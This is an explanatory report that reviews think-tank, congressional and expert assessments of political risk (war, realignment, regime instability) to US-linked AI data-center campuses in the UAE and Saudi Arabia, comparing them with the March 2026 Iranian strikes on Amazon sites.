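# Published assessments of political risk to US-operated AI campuses in the Gulf

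## The Gulf AI campuses and what counts as political risk

American technology companies and state-backed Gulf firms are building very large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Since 2024, think tanks, members of Congress and independent experts have published assessments of how the United States could lose the use or control of these sites. They assess political risk, which is the chance that a political event (a war, a government decision, a change of regime) damages an investment or takes it from its owner's control. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, so some of these assessments can now be compared with what happened.

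### What a site holds, and why companies build in the Gulf

An AI data center is a building full of servers that hold AI chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, which train AI models and run them for users. Operators measure a site by the electricity its equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), because power limits how many chips it can run. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) put the first 200 MW of the main Emirati project at about 100,000 Nvidia chips, or some 1,400 servers of 72 chips each. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, used the same ratio of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt in a January 2026 memo.

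Most of the money goes into the computing equipment. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that a 100 MW site in Riyadh will cost $1 billion to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, including chips. These are different kinds of estimates for sites in different countries, but they suggest that the building and its power and cooling plant make up only about a quarter of the cost per megawatt.

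The parts of a campus differ in what an attacker or a host government could do with them. Chips can be trucked away, unlike buildings and substations, but they lose value quickly because each new generation outperforms the last. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are files. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and the owner may not notice because the original is still in place. A site that runs a model for users has to hold its weights, so they could be exposed even if no one trains new models in the Gulf.

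Electricity is the part of a campus that the host government controls most. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A government that controls the grid can stop such a site by cutting its power, without interfering with the chips.

Companies come to the Gulf for power and land, which governments there can supply quickly. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes the region as an escape from regulatory obstacles in the United States. Location also helps, since nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for quick responses. The Gulf also offers capital. A Bloomberg story in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026),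 counts state-backed investors from the region among the most prominent backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In November 2026, Gulf funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, as Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. An AI company that depends on its hosts for both capital and electricity may hesitate to quarrel with them over a data center.

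### The projects in the UAE

President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes 5 GW of capacity on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, which makes it hard to separate a business partner's decisions from the government's.

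The campus's first gigawatt is Stargate UAE. *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a joint release from the Japanese investor SoftBank and its partners, sets out the roles. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides the network and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the release doesn't state its task. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the cost as $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. At those rates, the full 5 GW would cost between $150 billion and $190 billion.

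Very little of this exists yet. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026, that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. They were only then entering commissioning, the testing done before operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, but that estimate is based on satellite images from November 2025, before the war. Since then, the Emirati authorities have begun to revise the plan for the later phases, which will probably be spread across several sites instead of one. The campus has reportedly stopped using the name "Stargate" for its first phase.

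Microsoft's presence in the UAE is older and further along. Microsoft (2025) puts its spending there at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. Just over $7.3 billion of that falls before the end of 2025, including $1.5 billion for a stake in G42 and more than $4.6 billion for data centers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). A wire story carried by LexisNexis (2025) reports that Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW of data-center capacity in November 2025, to start coming online before the end of 2026. Khazna, G42's data-center arm, is responsible for delivering it.

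### The projects in Saudi Arabia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, although Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the oil company Aramco holds 49%. Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity, which would exceed that of the Abu Dhabi campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported the choice of a contractor in September 2026. That month, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt started work on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt hopes to sell computing power abroad from its $1 billion data center in NEOM, the development zone that includes Oxagon, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races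 to export compute from NEOM* (2026). The 100 MW site in Riyadh was still out to tender in October.

Two state loans to Humain in November 2026 give a better idea of the pace. One pays for enough chips to fill about 25 MW, and the other pays for grid connections sized for 1 GW, forty times as much. Humain is preparing for a large campus but has so far borrowed to buy chips for only a small one.

American firms take part in several ways. In October 2026 Humain added 84 MW to its agreement with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon is building a Saudi cloud region, a group of linked data centers, at an expected cost of $5.3 billion. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) gives its opening date as December 2026. Amazon has also promised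 up to 50 MW in a separate "AI zone" by 2028. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a project of about 500 MW with Humain in November 2025, but its ownership terms remain unclear.

### Who owns, operates and rents

These sites have very different arrangements, although people often call them all "US-operated". The published record is incomplete on the very details that matter for political risk.

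| Project | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 pays for the buildings; land title not public | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI; others not public |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | G42 to build; land title not public | Reportedly one fifth for G42, the rest for US companies | G42 with US companies, mostly unnamed | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
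| Microsoft in the UAE | Khazna delivers the 200 MW expansion; other terms not public | Microsoft, under its own export licences | Microsoft | Its cloud customers |
| Humain's sites | Humain, with DataVolt at Oxagon; land title not public | Humain for the first 25 MW; otherwise not public | Not public for most sites | An unnamed US customer for 50 MW |
| Amazon in Saudi Arabia | Not public | Not public | Amazon | Its cloud customers |

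(A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.)

G42 itself is the source for who builds and who operates Stargate UAE, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The evidence for the chips entry is weaker. Epoch AI judges that the chips "likely" belong to G42 and that OpenAI uses them, but the partners' launch release does not settle who owns them. Just Security warned early on that the US government would have the most to fear if G42 owned the whole cluster and US companies only had the exclusive right to rent their portion.

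If G42 locked the American operators out, it would clearly be expropriation if OpenAI or Oracle owned the chips. If G42 owned them, it would be breaking a contract over its own property, and Washington would have a harder case to make. Microsoft is in a stronger legal position because it has its own chips and licences, although part of its new capacity will be in buildings from a G42 subsidiary. The American customer that rents 50 MW from Humain may have little more than a contract with a foreign state company.

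### Triggers and outcomes

The assessments deal with three triggers, or events that turn political risk into loss: war, realignment and regime instability. War means an armed attack on the site, the host country, or the power lines and cables the site needs. Realignment is a host government's move away from the United States, towards China or a more independent position, without a change of rulers. Regime instability is a coup, contested succession, uprising or collapse that changes who rules.

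The resulting US losses can take four forms. Destruction means that the chips are physically destroyed and someone has to buy new ones. Interruption means that most of the hardware is intact but can't be used for a time because the site has lost its power, network, staff or insurance. The Amazon case involved both, since the company's services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the strikes. The loss from an interruption is greater than the months of missed use, because chips keep ageing while idle.

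A host government uses coercive leverage when it signals that permits, electricity or access could become difficult and demands, for example, more chips, fewer conditions or silence on another dispute. It can do this without causing an outage. Outsiders are least likely to observe this outcome because a threat may succeed in private. Seizure means that the host government or another armed actor takes physical or legal control of the data center or its chips. Theft of model weights may accompany a seizure, but a spy could also steal them in peacetime.

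Triggers and outcomes do not match one to one. War can end in seizure if an invader holds the ground, but a friendly government under bombardment may also ration electricity and interrupt a site that no missile has hit. Realignment leads most naturally to leverage and, in the extreme case, to seizure. A new regime might honour every contract, loot the building, or do something in between. Rating "the risk to Gulf data centers" as high or low is therefore of little use unless the assessment specifies both the trigger and the outcome. Washington can also cause a loss by restricting or withdrawing the licences under which the chips are supplied.

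### US policy from 2023 to July 2026

An export licence is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods, and it can carry conditions. The policy on AI chips for the Gulf changed direction more than once:

- October 2023: the Commerce Department required licences for advanced AI chips bound for the Gulf states.
- April 2024: Microsoft invested in G42, and the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and export controls after consulting both governments.
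- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide framework for exports of chips and model weights.
- May 12, 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.
- May 15, 2025: the US and UAE governments presented the Abu Dhabi campus.
- September 2025: the Commerce Department approved new licences for Microsoft's Emirati data centers.
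- November 19, 2025: it authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain.
- July 2026: it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured export category made up mostly of close allies.

A figure from May 2025 press reports recurs throughout the debate. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* gives the same split and calls the quota guaranteed. Just Security more cautiously attributed the figure to media reports and noted that the administration had yet to disclose crucial details. At the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, the quota would fill a gigawatt of capacity a year and the whole campus in five years. The November approval for G42 covered 7% of one year's quota, enough for about 70 MW. An assessment based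 on the May figure therefore evaluates a plan much larger than the early approvals allowed.

### What kinds of document these are

Most of the literature is short think-tank commentary in which a specialist, often a former official, argues from public facts and uses few numbers. Readers can check the argument but have to trust the author's sense of the odds. The Middle East Institute's memo, published the month before the war with Iran began, is a fair example. Its author, Mohammed Soliman, calls Saudi Arabia and the UAE "trusted hubs" and asks the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements and a delivery timetable. The memo mentions physical site security once, as an item for those requirements, and does not mention war or seizure.

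A modelling paper quantifies the risk using the yearly chance of attack, the share of the site lost and the time to rebuild. At the $7.6 billion estimate for the first 200 MW, a 2% yearly chance of losing everything gives an expected loss of $152 million a year, and a 5% chance gives $380 million. The calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumed chance, which commentary seldom does. But the calculation cannot supply that chance, so a precise result may rest on a guess.

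Letters from members of Congress are political acts that put questions to a cabinet secretary or a company, usually with a deadline, but a letter alone does not oblige anyone to answer. The signatories may have heard classified briefings or may be relying on press reports, and readers often cannot tell which from the text. A letter is good evidence of what legislators fear and of what the administration has not told them, but poor evidence that the feared event is likely.

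## Warnings before the deals, 2024 to early 2025

The first detailed warnings appeared in 2024, before anyone had announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. At the time, officials in Washington were worried about Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted American companies to keep their most important AI clusters out of the region. After visiting the UAE, researchers writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, were willing to support Microsoft's project but wary of G42's larger plans.

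### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay, covers the Gulf in only a few pages, but those pages depend on the forecast that fills most of the others. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher, which he treats as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A company could then run millions of copies, do a decade of research in about a year and reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He expected a country with a lead of a year or more in superintelligence to defeat its rivals as thoroughly as the US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, and thought even a few months' lead might be enough.

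Such systems would need enormous clusters, groups of chips that work together on one model. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest would draw 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW by 2030. He thought electricity would run short before chips did, so Gulf rulers' offers of power and money would tempt companies. He also thought the planned sites, which executives saw as places to run commercial products, might well end up being used to train and run superintelligence.

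Aschenbrenner compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits there, and putting the AGI data center abroad to storing nuclear bombs there. He argues that the host government could steal the model weights, which is easier with physical access to the machines, and that the weights might end up in China. The host could also seize the site and run AGI itself once the international race became tense. Even a ruler who did neither could use the threat of doing so as leverage, and Aschenbrenner cites America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s as a precedent.

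In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essay, Aschenbrenner and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed what would happen if Gulf states hosted a quarter of the computing capacity and seized it. Aschenbrenner said the other side would then have an advantage of only 3 to 1. Patel objected that the ratio might not matter, because runaway progress might start only once someone could run a certain number of AI researchers, say 100 million. Aschenbrenner answered that even 33 million could do a great deal, perhaps including designing new biological weapons. By this reasoning, a host could be dangerous without catching up with the United States, but it would need the model weights as well as the chips. Aschenbrenner's example assumes that it has stolen both.

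Patel also distinguished training from inference, which means running finished models for users. He said companies could presumably spread inference sites across the country, but they meant to do a whole training run at a single new site. Aschenbrenner replied that the two were hard to tell apart. He said reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from its own attempts, looks much like inference, and an operator can link separate sites later. In the essay, he adds that inference sites will probably have weaker protection.

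He took one objection more seriously, that Gulf states would turn to China if American companies refused them. He would let the UAE buy AI products and run the previous generation of models, but he saw no reason to offer it a part in developing AGI. Without American help, he argued, the UAE had money but no leading AI lab and no free access to Nvidia's chips. He recommended building the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, using natural gas or much faster permits for other power sources.

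### Which steps need the forecast

Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can still accept parts of this argument, because physical access makes theft easier whatever model is running on the machines. How much harm a theft would do depends on whether that forecast is right. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model until shortly before the essay, would not help China much.

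His account of security at American AI labs also weakens the short-term case against Gulf sites. He describes labs in San Francisco as so careless that Chinese spies could easily steal their secrets. If he is right, keeping the weights out of Abu Dhabi protects them very little until the labs improve their security at home, after which the location of the machines matters much more.

Seizure is the risk that depends most on the forecast of superintelligence. Ordinarily, a government that seized a data center would get ageing chips and lose its supply of new ones, the American engineers, and probably much foreign investment, so only a desperate or very foolish government would do it. But if the site could produce superintelligence, one successful seizure might bring so much power that the lost supplies would no longer matter. A false forecast could also lead to a seizure if the ruler believed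 it.

The leverage argument requires the fewest assumptions. A host government could have leverage over even an ordinary cloud data center, as long as the company can't easily move the work elsewhere. The comparison with oil doesn't depend on AGI, but it is weak in one respect. Oil importers had few quick substitutes, while a company with most of its capacity in the United States could replace a small Gulf site at some cost. The host's leverage therefore depends on its share of the company's capacity.

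Aschenbrenner offers little evidence about the host countries. He calls Middle Eastern rulers "capricious" but does not examine how the UAE or Saudi Arabia have treated foreign investors. The passage links to a 2023 New York Times article on G42 and China, which is relevant to the theft of model weights but hardly to the seizure of data centers. He also does not consider a coup in a host country. He fears instead that superintelligence would let dictators rule without any risk of coups or uprisings.

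He also has a financial stake in the general forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that he now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's principles, with large bets on power generation for AI.

### The experts Transformer interviewed

In late 2024 the AI news site Transformer interviewed specialists whose concerns don't depend on superintelligence. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, a US policy research organisation, expected companies to find it "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights if they build abroad". Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project agreed that China could steal models much more easily from a foreign site, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to prevent or investigate thefts abroad. His point about intelligence agencies is more specific than Aschenbrenner's claim, because it concerns what the United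 States can do on foreign soil and doesn't require judging a ruler's character.

Pilz also described losses other than model theft. A host could smuggle chips to China, rent computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, or train models and send them to China. The data center would keep running, and its American partner might not notice. Pilz added that the country where the chips are located has more say over who may use them and under which rules. A host can gain that influence through ordinary legislation, without making threats.

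Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, explained why companies might go to the Gulf anyway. He co-wrote a report projecting that AI data centers would need another 130 GW of power worldwide by 2030, while total American generation was likely to grow by only 30 GW. Fist thought the United States could probably build no more than a few 5 GW data centers by then, even with government help. Aschenbrenner had calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells could supply a 100 GW cluster and that the necessary power plants would cost about $100 billion. If Aschenbrenner was right about the gas, American companies could avoid the Gulf's political risk by building at home, but on Fist's numbers that would slow American AI.

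Fist favoured selling chips to foreign data centres with conditions attached. The US government had just opened a programme that gave approved foreign data centres easier access to chips if they met security standards. Transformer added that a complete ban might push Arab governments towards China, and that the value of any conditions would depend on enforcement.

### The CSIS visit to the UAE

Gregory Allen, Georgia Adamson, Lennart Heim and Sam Winter-Levy wrote CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published in January 2025, after a research trip in October 2024. They spoke to senior Emirati officials, American and allied officials, and executives at Microsoft and G42, and toured a 21 MW data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The Emirati embassy suggested and arranged some of the meetings. The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the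 delegation, but RAND paid for its own staff. The government had no say in the text.

Many of the interviewees wanted Washington to approve more chip exports, and most spoke anonymously. Their statements are good evidence of what Abu Dhabi and its partners wanted Americans to believe, but much weaker evidence of what the Emirati government would do in a crisis.

At the data center, the four researchers saw what looked like normal commercial protection against hackers, disloyal employees and break-ins. G42 said it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a US government standard, on top of the conditions in its export licences, but the researchers could not fully verify this. Their larger doubt was whether commercial security could stop a state such as China. They cited a RAND analysis concluding that AI companies and cloud providers, whether American or Emirati, did not yet protect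 model weights well enough.

Part of the weakness that Mahmood described also exists in the United States. At a Gulf site, however, the intruder might be the host government. Locks, guards and staff checks work best when the local police are on the operator's side. The researchers named China as the adversary and did not test what would happen if the UAE wanted to break in.

The researchers called the UAE a "swing state", a country that does not take sides between the United States and China and that either might win over with technology. Emirati officials repeatedly told the researchers that the UAE was willing to give up Chinese AI because they believed American technology was ahead. If the United States lost its lead, the researchers wrote, the UAE could turn to Chinese companies, as it had done for 5G mobile networks. The loss of that lead would therefore be a specific cause of realignment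 that outsiders can watch for.

The evidence that the UAE had already broken with China was mixed. G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and, by its own account, scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched G42 remove equipment made by Huawei, China's largest telecoms supplier. But the stakes had reportedly gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of Khazna, was still working with Huawei, and the Emirati air force had trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024. One senior Emirati strategist called a complete break with China "anathema".

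A Microsoft executive argued that the UAE would soon find it too difficult to switch back to Chinese technology because its software and services would depend on American systems. The CSIS team was sceptical, since G42 had skilled engineers and was already buying from several chip suppliers. The team saw China's inability to make enough advanced chips as a stronger constraint, but Chinese manufacturers could overcome it.

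They also reported evidence relevant to Aschenbrenner's fear of seizure. A foreign official told two of them that several Emirati leaders were "true believers" in AGI. The official said Sheikh Tahnoun expected AI to be able to do any human job soon and saw this as an economic and security revolution. This is one anonymous remark, but it suggests that Tahnoun, who controls G42, might value the chips for roughly the reasons Aschenbrenner gave. However, the same belief would also make him reluctant to lose American supplies before that happened.

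G42 executives said they could build about 5 GW of data centers inside the UAE, roughly thirty times the 160 MW of Microsoft's three new sites. CSIS also reproduced a forecast by the consultancy PwC that Emirati generating capacity would exceed consumption by 5.4 GW in 2030. Data centers drawing 5 GW would use nearly all of that surplus. The government would have to put data centers ahead of other uses or build more power plants, and either choice would give it influence over how fast the American operators could grow.

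The political change that came up in the four researchers' interviews was in the United States. Emirati officials complained that US export rules kept shifting between administrations, and one objected to an export category that put the UAE alongside "our crazy neighbors". The researchers did not discuss a regional war, a coup or a contested succession. They recommended that Washington support Microsoft's projects, question the UAE closely about its other ties to China, and stay cautious about G42's wider ambitions.

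### How the predictions turned out

CSIS's reporting on the scale of G42's ambitions held up well, as the US and Emirati presidents presented a campus of exactly 5 GW four months later. The timetable was less reliable. G42 had planned to reach several gigawatts by the end of 2027, partly outside the UAE, but the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi was only starting tests in December 2026.

Interconnected's *The Middle East Swings to American AI*, written just after the May 2025 deals, judged that the region had swung decidedly to the American side, "at least for now". In July 2026 the UAE also got the better export category its officials had asked for. American policy was as changeable as those officials had feared, but this time the change favoured them. The CSIS researchers had expected the Biden administration's diffusion rule to help keep the expansion under American control, since it gave companies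 like Microsoft easier terms than local companies, but the rule lasted four months. Phenomenal World's *The Arab monarchies turn to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the more transactional approach that replaced it.

Aschenbrenner was right that American companies would build large clusters in the Gulf, though he did not expect Washington to promote them. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of the political changes Aschenbrenner proposed had not happened. AI's progress strengthens the part of his argument that depends on his AI forecast, but the Gulf's share is still small. He told Patel that AGI would probably need a cluster in the 10 GW range, and Abu Dhabi now has 200 MW, or 2% of that. Dubach's entry on the Gulf lists construction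 and chip approvals, but no theft or seizure.

The disagreement over American power is partly settled. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5 GW site in Louisiana, larger than the whole Abu Dhabi campus, and developers had more than 250 GW of new gas capacity in preparation nationwide. But Dubach also reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines, while Aschenbrenner had expected whole plants to take about two years. Aschenbrenner was right that American companies can build very large sites at home, but building is slow enough that the Gulf's offer of quick power still attracts them.

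Neither Aschenbrenner nor the CSIS researchers had treated a regional war as a threat to Gulf sites, but war did the first serious damage. Aschenbrenner came closest, since he expected rival powers to consider attacking each other's superintelligence clusters and wanted the US government to defend its own. But he was thinking of a contest with China, and he cited Iran's 2024 missile attack on Israel to show how well superior technology could stop missiles. In March 2026, some of Iran's missiles and drones got through to Amazon's data centers. A month later, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) assessed the region's prospects in light of the war.

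## Think-tank analyses of the May 2025 deals

After Trump announced the Emirati and Saudi deals in May 2025, the debate in Washington shifted from whether American companies should build in the Gulf to how much say the United States would have over the sites once the chips were there. Most analysts focused on bargaining power and China, and few considered the possibility of an attack.

### What each side can withhold

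Just Security asked how leverage would shift over the years the deals would take to carry out. Washington could withdraw or limit export licences if it thought a Gulf government had broken the terms. The host government could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, either because it thought the Americans had broken their word or because AI had become so important that it wanted more control.

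The article lists these options without ranking them. When each side would be strongest depends on what it still has to withhold:

| | Before the chips arrive | After the chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| United States and its companies | Export licences and the chips themselves | Later shipments, replacements, software, engineers, newer models |
| Host government | Payment, investment in American companies, land and power, distance from China | Later payments and investment, electricity, access to the site, the chips |

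Washington has more bargaining power before the chips are delivered, because it can refuse an export licence and leave the host with an expensive, empty building. Power often shifts to the host afterwards, a pattern political economists call an obsolescing bargain. For example, a foreign company has more bargaining power until it has invested in a mine or refinery. The host government can then demand better terms, because the company can't move what it has built.

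Because chips arrive in batches, a host that seized a campus early would lose later shipments. Just Security put the capacity of the full Abu Dhabi campus at up to 2.5 million chips. At the reported quota of 500,000 a year, a seizure after one year would gain the UAE 500,000 chips and forfeit the 2 million still to come. After four years, it would gain 2 million and forfeit 500,000. But if operators had to replace chips every five years, even a full campus would need 500,000 new ones a year, so Washington would always have another shipment to withhold. That might not deter a ruler who expected the machines already on site to produce superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner feared.

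The licence that G42 received in November 2025 covered 35,000 chips, or 1.4% of the planned total, which left Washington with leverage over the rest. The US government has since given up part of that leverage. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that disputes within the administration had stalled the promised exports by the summer of 2026 and that Emirati leaders were growing frustrated. On July 14 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced AI chips for the UAE. Officials could previously hold up a shipment by leaving an application unanswered. To stop one now, they would probably have to change a published rule and quarrel openly with Abu Dhabi.

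G42's data centers in the United States may also deter it from seizing American chips in Abu Dhabi. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that G42 has to build an equivalent facility in the United States for every one it builds in the UAE. If G42 seized the chips, US courts and sanctions could reach its American facilities. Those facilities would be little deterrent, though, if G42 built the Emirati ones first.

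A threat to punish violations also requires both sides to know what a violation is, and the terms published in 2025 did not make this clear. According to Just Security, it was unclear what information the US government would receive about the sites, who would have remote access to them, or what penalties Washington could impose. The hosts also had reason for doubt, because the hastily made deals might not survive a change of party in Congress and the White House. A host that expects the next president to cut off its chips has less to lose by acting first.

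### Partnership with a ceiling

Egan, a former Australian government official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports the Gulf deals but would keep the training of the most capable models in the United States and its closest allies. Partners such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia would get "subfrontier" computing, which is too little to train the world's leading models.

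Egan's leading concern is that the UAE might become strong enough to do without American partners, and she asks what would follow if it had more computing power than the United States. The CSIS researchers had described a different route to realignment, in which the UAE turns to China because American technology has fallen behind. In Egan's scenario, the United States could lose influence over the UAE even if its technology stayed ahead, because it would already have delivered enough of that technology.

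Egan's own figures suggest that the ceiling would be hard to keep. She cites one estimate that training a leading model will take 5 GW by 2030, and another that it could take 8 GW. G42 plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which on the lower estimate could train such a model by itself if it worked as a single cluster. Just Security quotes an unnamed administration official who suggested that the G42 deal could put the most powerful training site of 2029 in the UAE. Egan's recommendations for the Gulf don't put a number on the ceiling, so it is unclear whether the campus she supports already exceeds it. The UAE plans to spread later phases over several sites, which would make one huge training run harder, though operators can link sites.

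Companies also have reason to resist such a limit because, according to Egan, new data centers in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. She would send the overflow of frontier work to Australia, which has shared the secret intelligence base at Pine Gap with the United States since the 1960s. The base is a useful precedent for American operators on foreign soil, but Australia, unlike the Gulf states, is a democracy and a treaty ally, and it would still have to find the electricity.

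She worries about the two Gulf hosts for different reasons. The UAE had promised to cut its ties to Chinese AI, but Saudi Arabia had not. Huawei is Saudi Arabia's main 5G supplier, and the kingdom's trade with China rose from $67 billion in 2020 to $107 billion in 2023. Yet the Saudi officials and executives she spoke to cared as much about start-ups and training young people as about computing power. A government with those priorities has less to gain from seizing a data center, but it also has less reason to give up Chinese suppliers to keep one.

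Some of the advantages that Egan sees in the Gulf are also risks, although she doesn't present them that way. She notes that the Saudi ruler can change a law within weeks if it stands in the way of his plans, and that hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial power in the UAE. That is why permits come quickly, but also why an American company in a dispute with the ruler could not count on a local court or parliament to protect its contract.

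The other danger she stresses is the diversion of chips to China. She cites an estimate that smugglers got about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, more than a quarter of the UAE's reported yearly quota. The US agency that polices such exports had $57 million a year for enforcement. Diversion can happen without a war, coup or change of policy in the host country if a customer is dishonest and inspectors are too overworked to catch it.

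Egan expects the UAE to resist strict security conditions but eventually accept them, because nobody else can supply the chips. She also proposes that the US and the UAE build together elsewhere, as Microsoft and G42 are doing with a $1 billion data center in Kenya. The Emiratis would contribute capital and their connections in Africa and get American chips sooner, giving them a continuing reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

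### Who would run the machines

Control of a site also depends on who operates it from day to day. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, compared four deals from public documents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. As of October 2025, he found these arrangements:

| Deal | Who runs the AI systems | Who controls the building | Security agreement beyond export licences |
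|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft | G42 | A binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle | G42 | Only the general US–UAE partnership |
| Amazon and Humain | Amazon runs the cloud, Humain its own models | Not public | None published |
| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | Humain | None published |

Microsoft's deal ranks best of the four. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties from arbitrators in London rather than an Emirati court. Chavez once led Microsoft's US public policy work, which is a reason to treat that ranking with caution, but the partners in the other three deals had published nothing comparable. The protection appears to cover only the systems Microsoft itself runs in G42's buildings, and arbitrators can only award money, not recover lost chips.

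Humain, a Saudi state company, would own and run everything it bought from Nvidia, so seizure hardly applies. The United States could instead lose influence over how Humain uses the chips. Chavez's comparison therefore suggests that a single estimate of the seizure risk for "the Gulf" would mix sites where an American company has a lot to lose with sites where it has already sold the equipment.

Chavez's most original concern is "drift", the slow movement of a licensed site out of American supervision. He imagines an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then power and cooling, then another building. Each step looks compliant, but the result is a site that no American official has assessed. A host that wanted more control could get it this way without a crisis, and Washington would have no obvious moment to object.

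American officials might not even notice a breach, because no US agency had the job of monitoring how customers abroad used exported AI systems. The government would have to rely mostly on revoking licences after something had gone wrong. Chavez points out that revocation is expensive and politically difficult. A host may therefore conclude that Washington would put up with small breaches.

Egan also thinks the deals may give Gulf states leverage over the United States, rather than the reverse. Gulf money helps to pay for American AI companies, and a company that needs it might keep quiet about human rights or serve a Gulf customer ahead of the US government when chips are short. Egan lists about $7 billion of Emirati money for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project in the United States, and a $30 billion infrastructure partnership with Microsoft and the investment firm BlackRock. Emirati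 assets in America therefore give the UAE influence in ordinary times, although they also give it a reason to behave well in a legal dispute.

When Chavez wrote in October 2025, Humain had no published export licence, but the Commerce Department authorised its first large purchase the following month. He also put the cost of Stargate UAE at about $14.4 billion, less than half of later estimates, so more is at stake than he assumed. The UAE's new export category makes his comparison more relevant there, because with fewer licence conditions the American side depends more on its contracts and on having its own people operate the campuses.

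### The warning about drones

None of these three analyses seriously considered an attack. Just Security mentioned regional instability only as something that might strain Gulf budgets. Egan wanted physical security in the Gulf to protect intellectual property. She counted safety from most physical threats among Australia's advantages but did not ask how the Gulf compared. Chavez's six areas of uncertainty do not include war.

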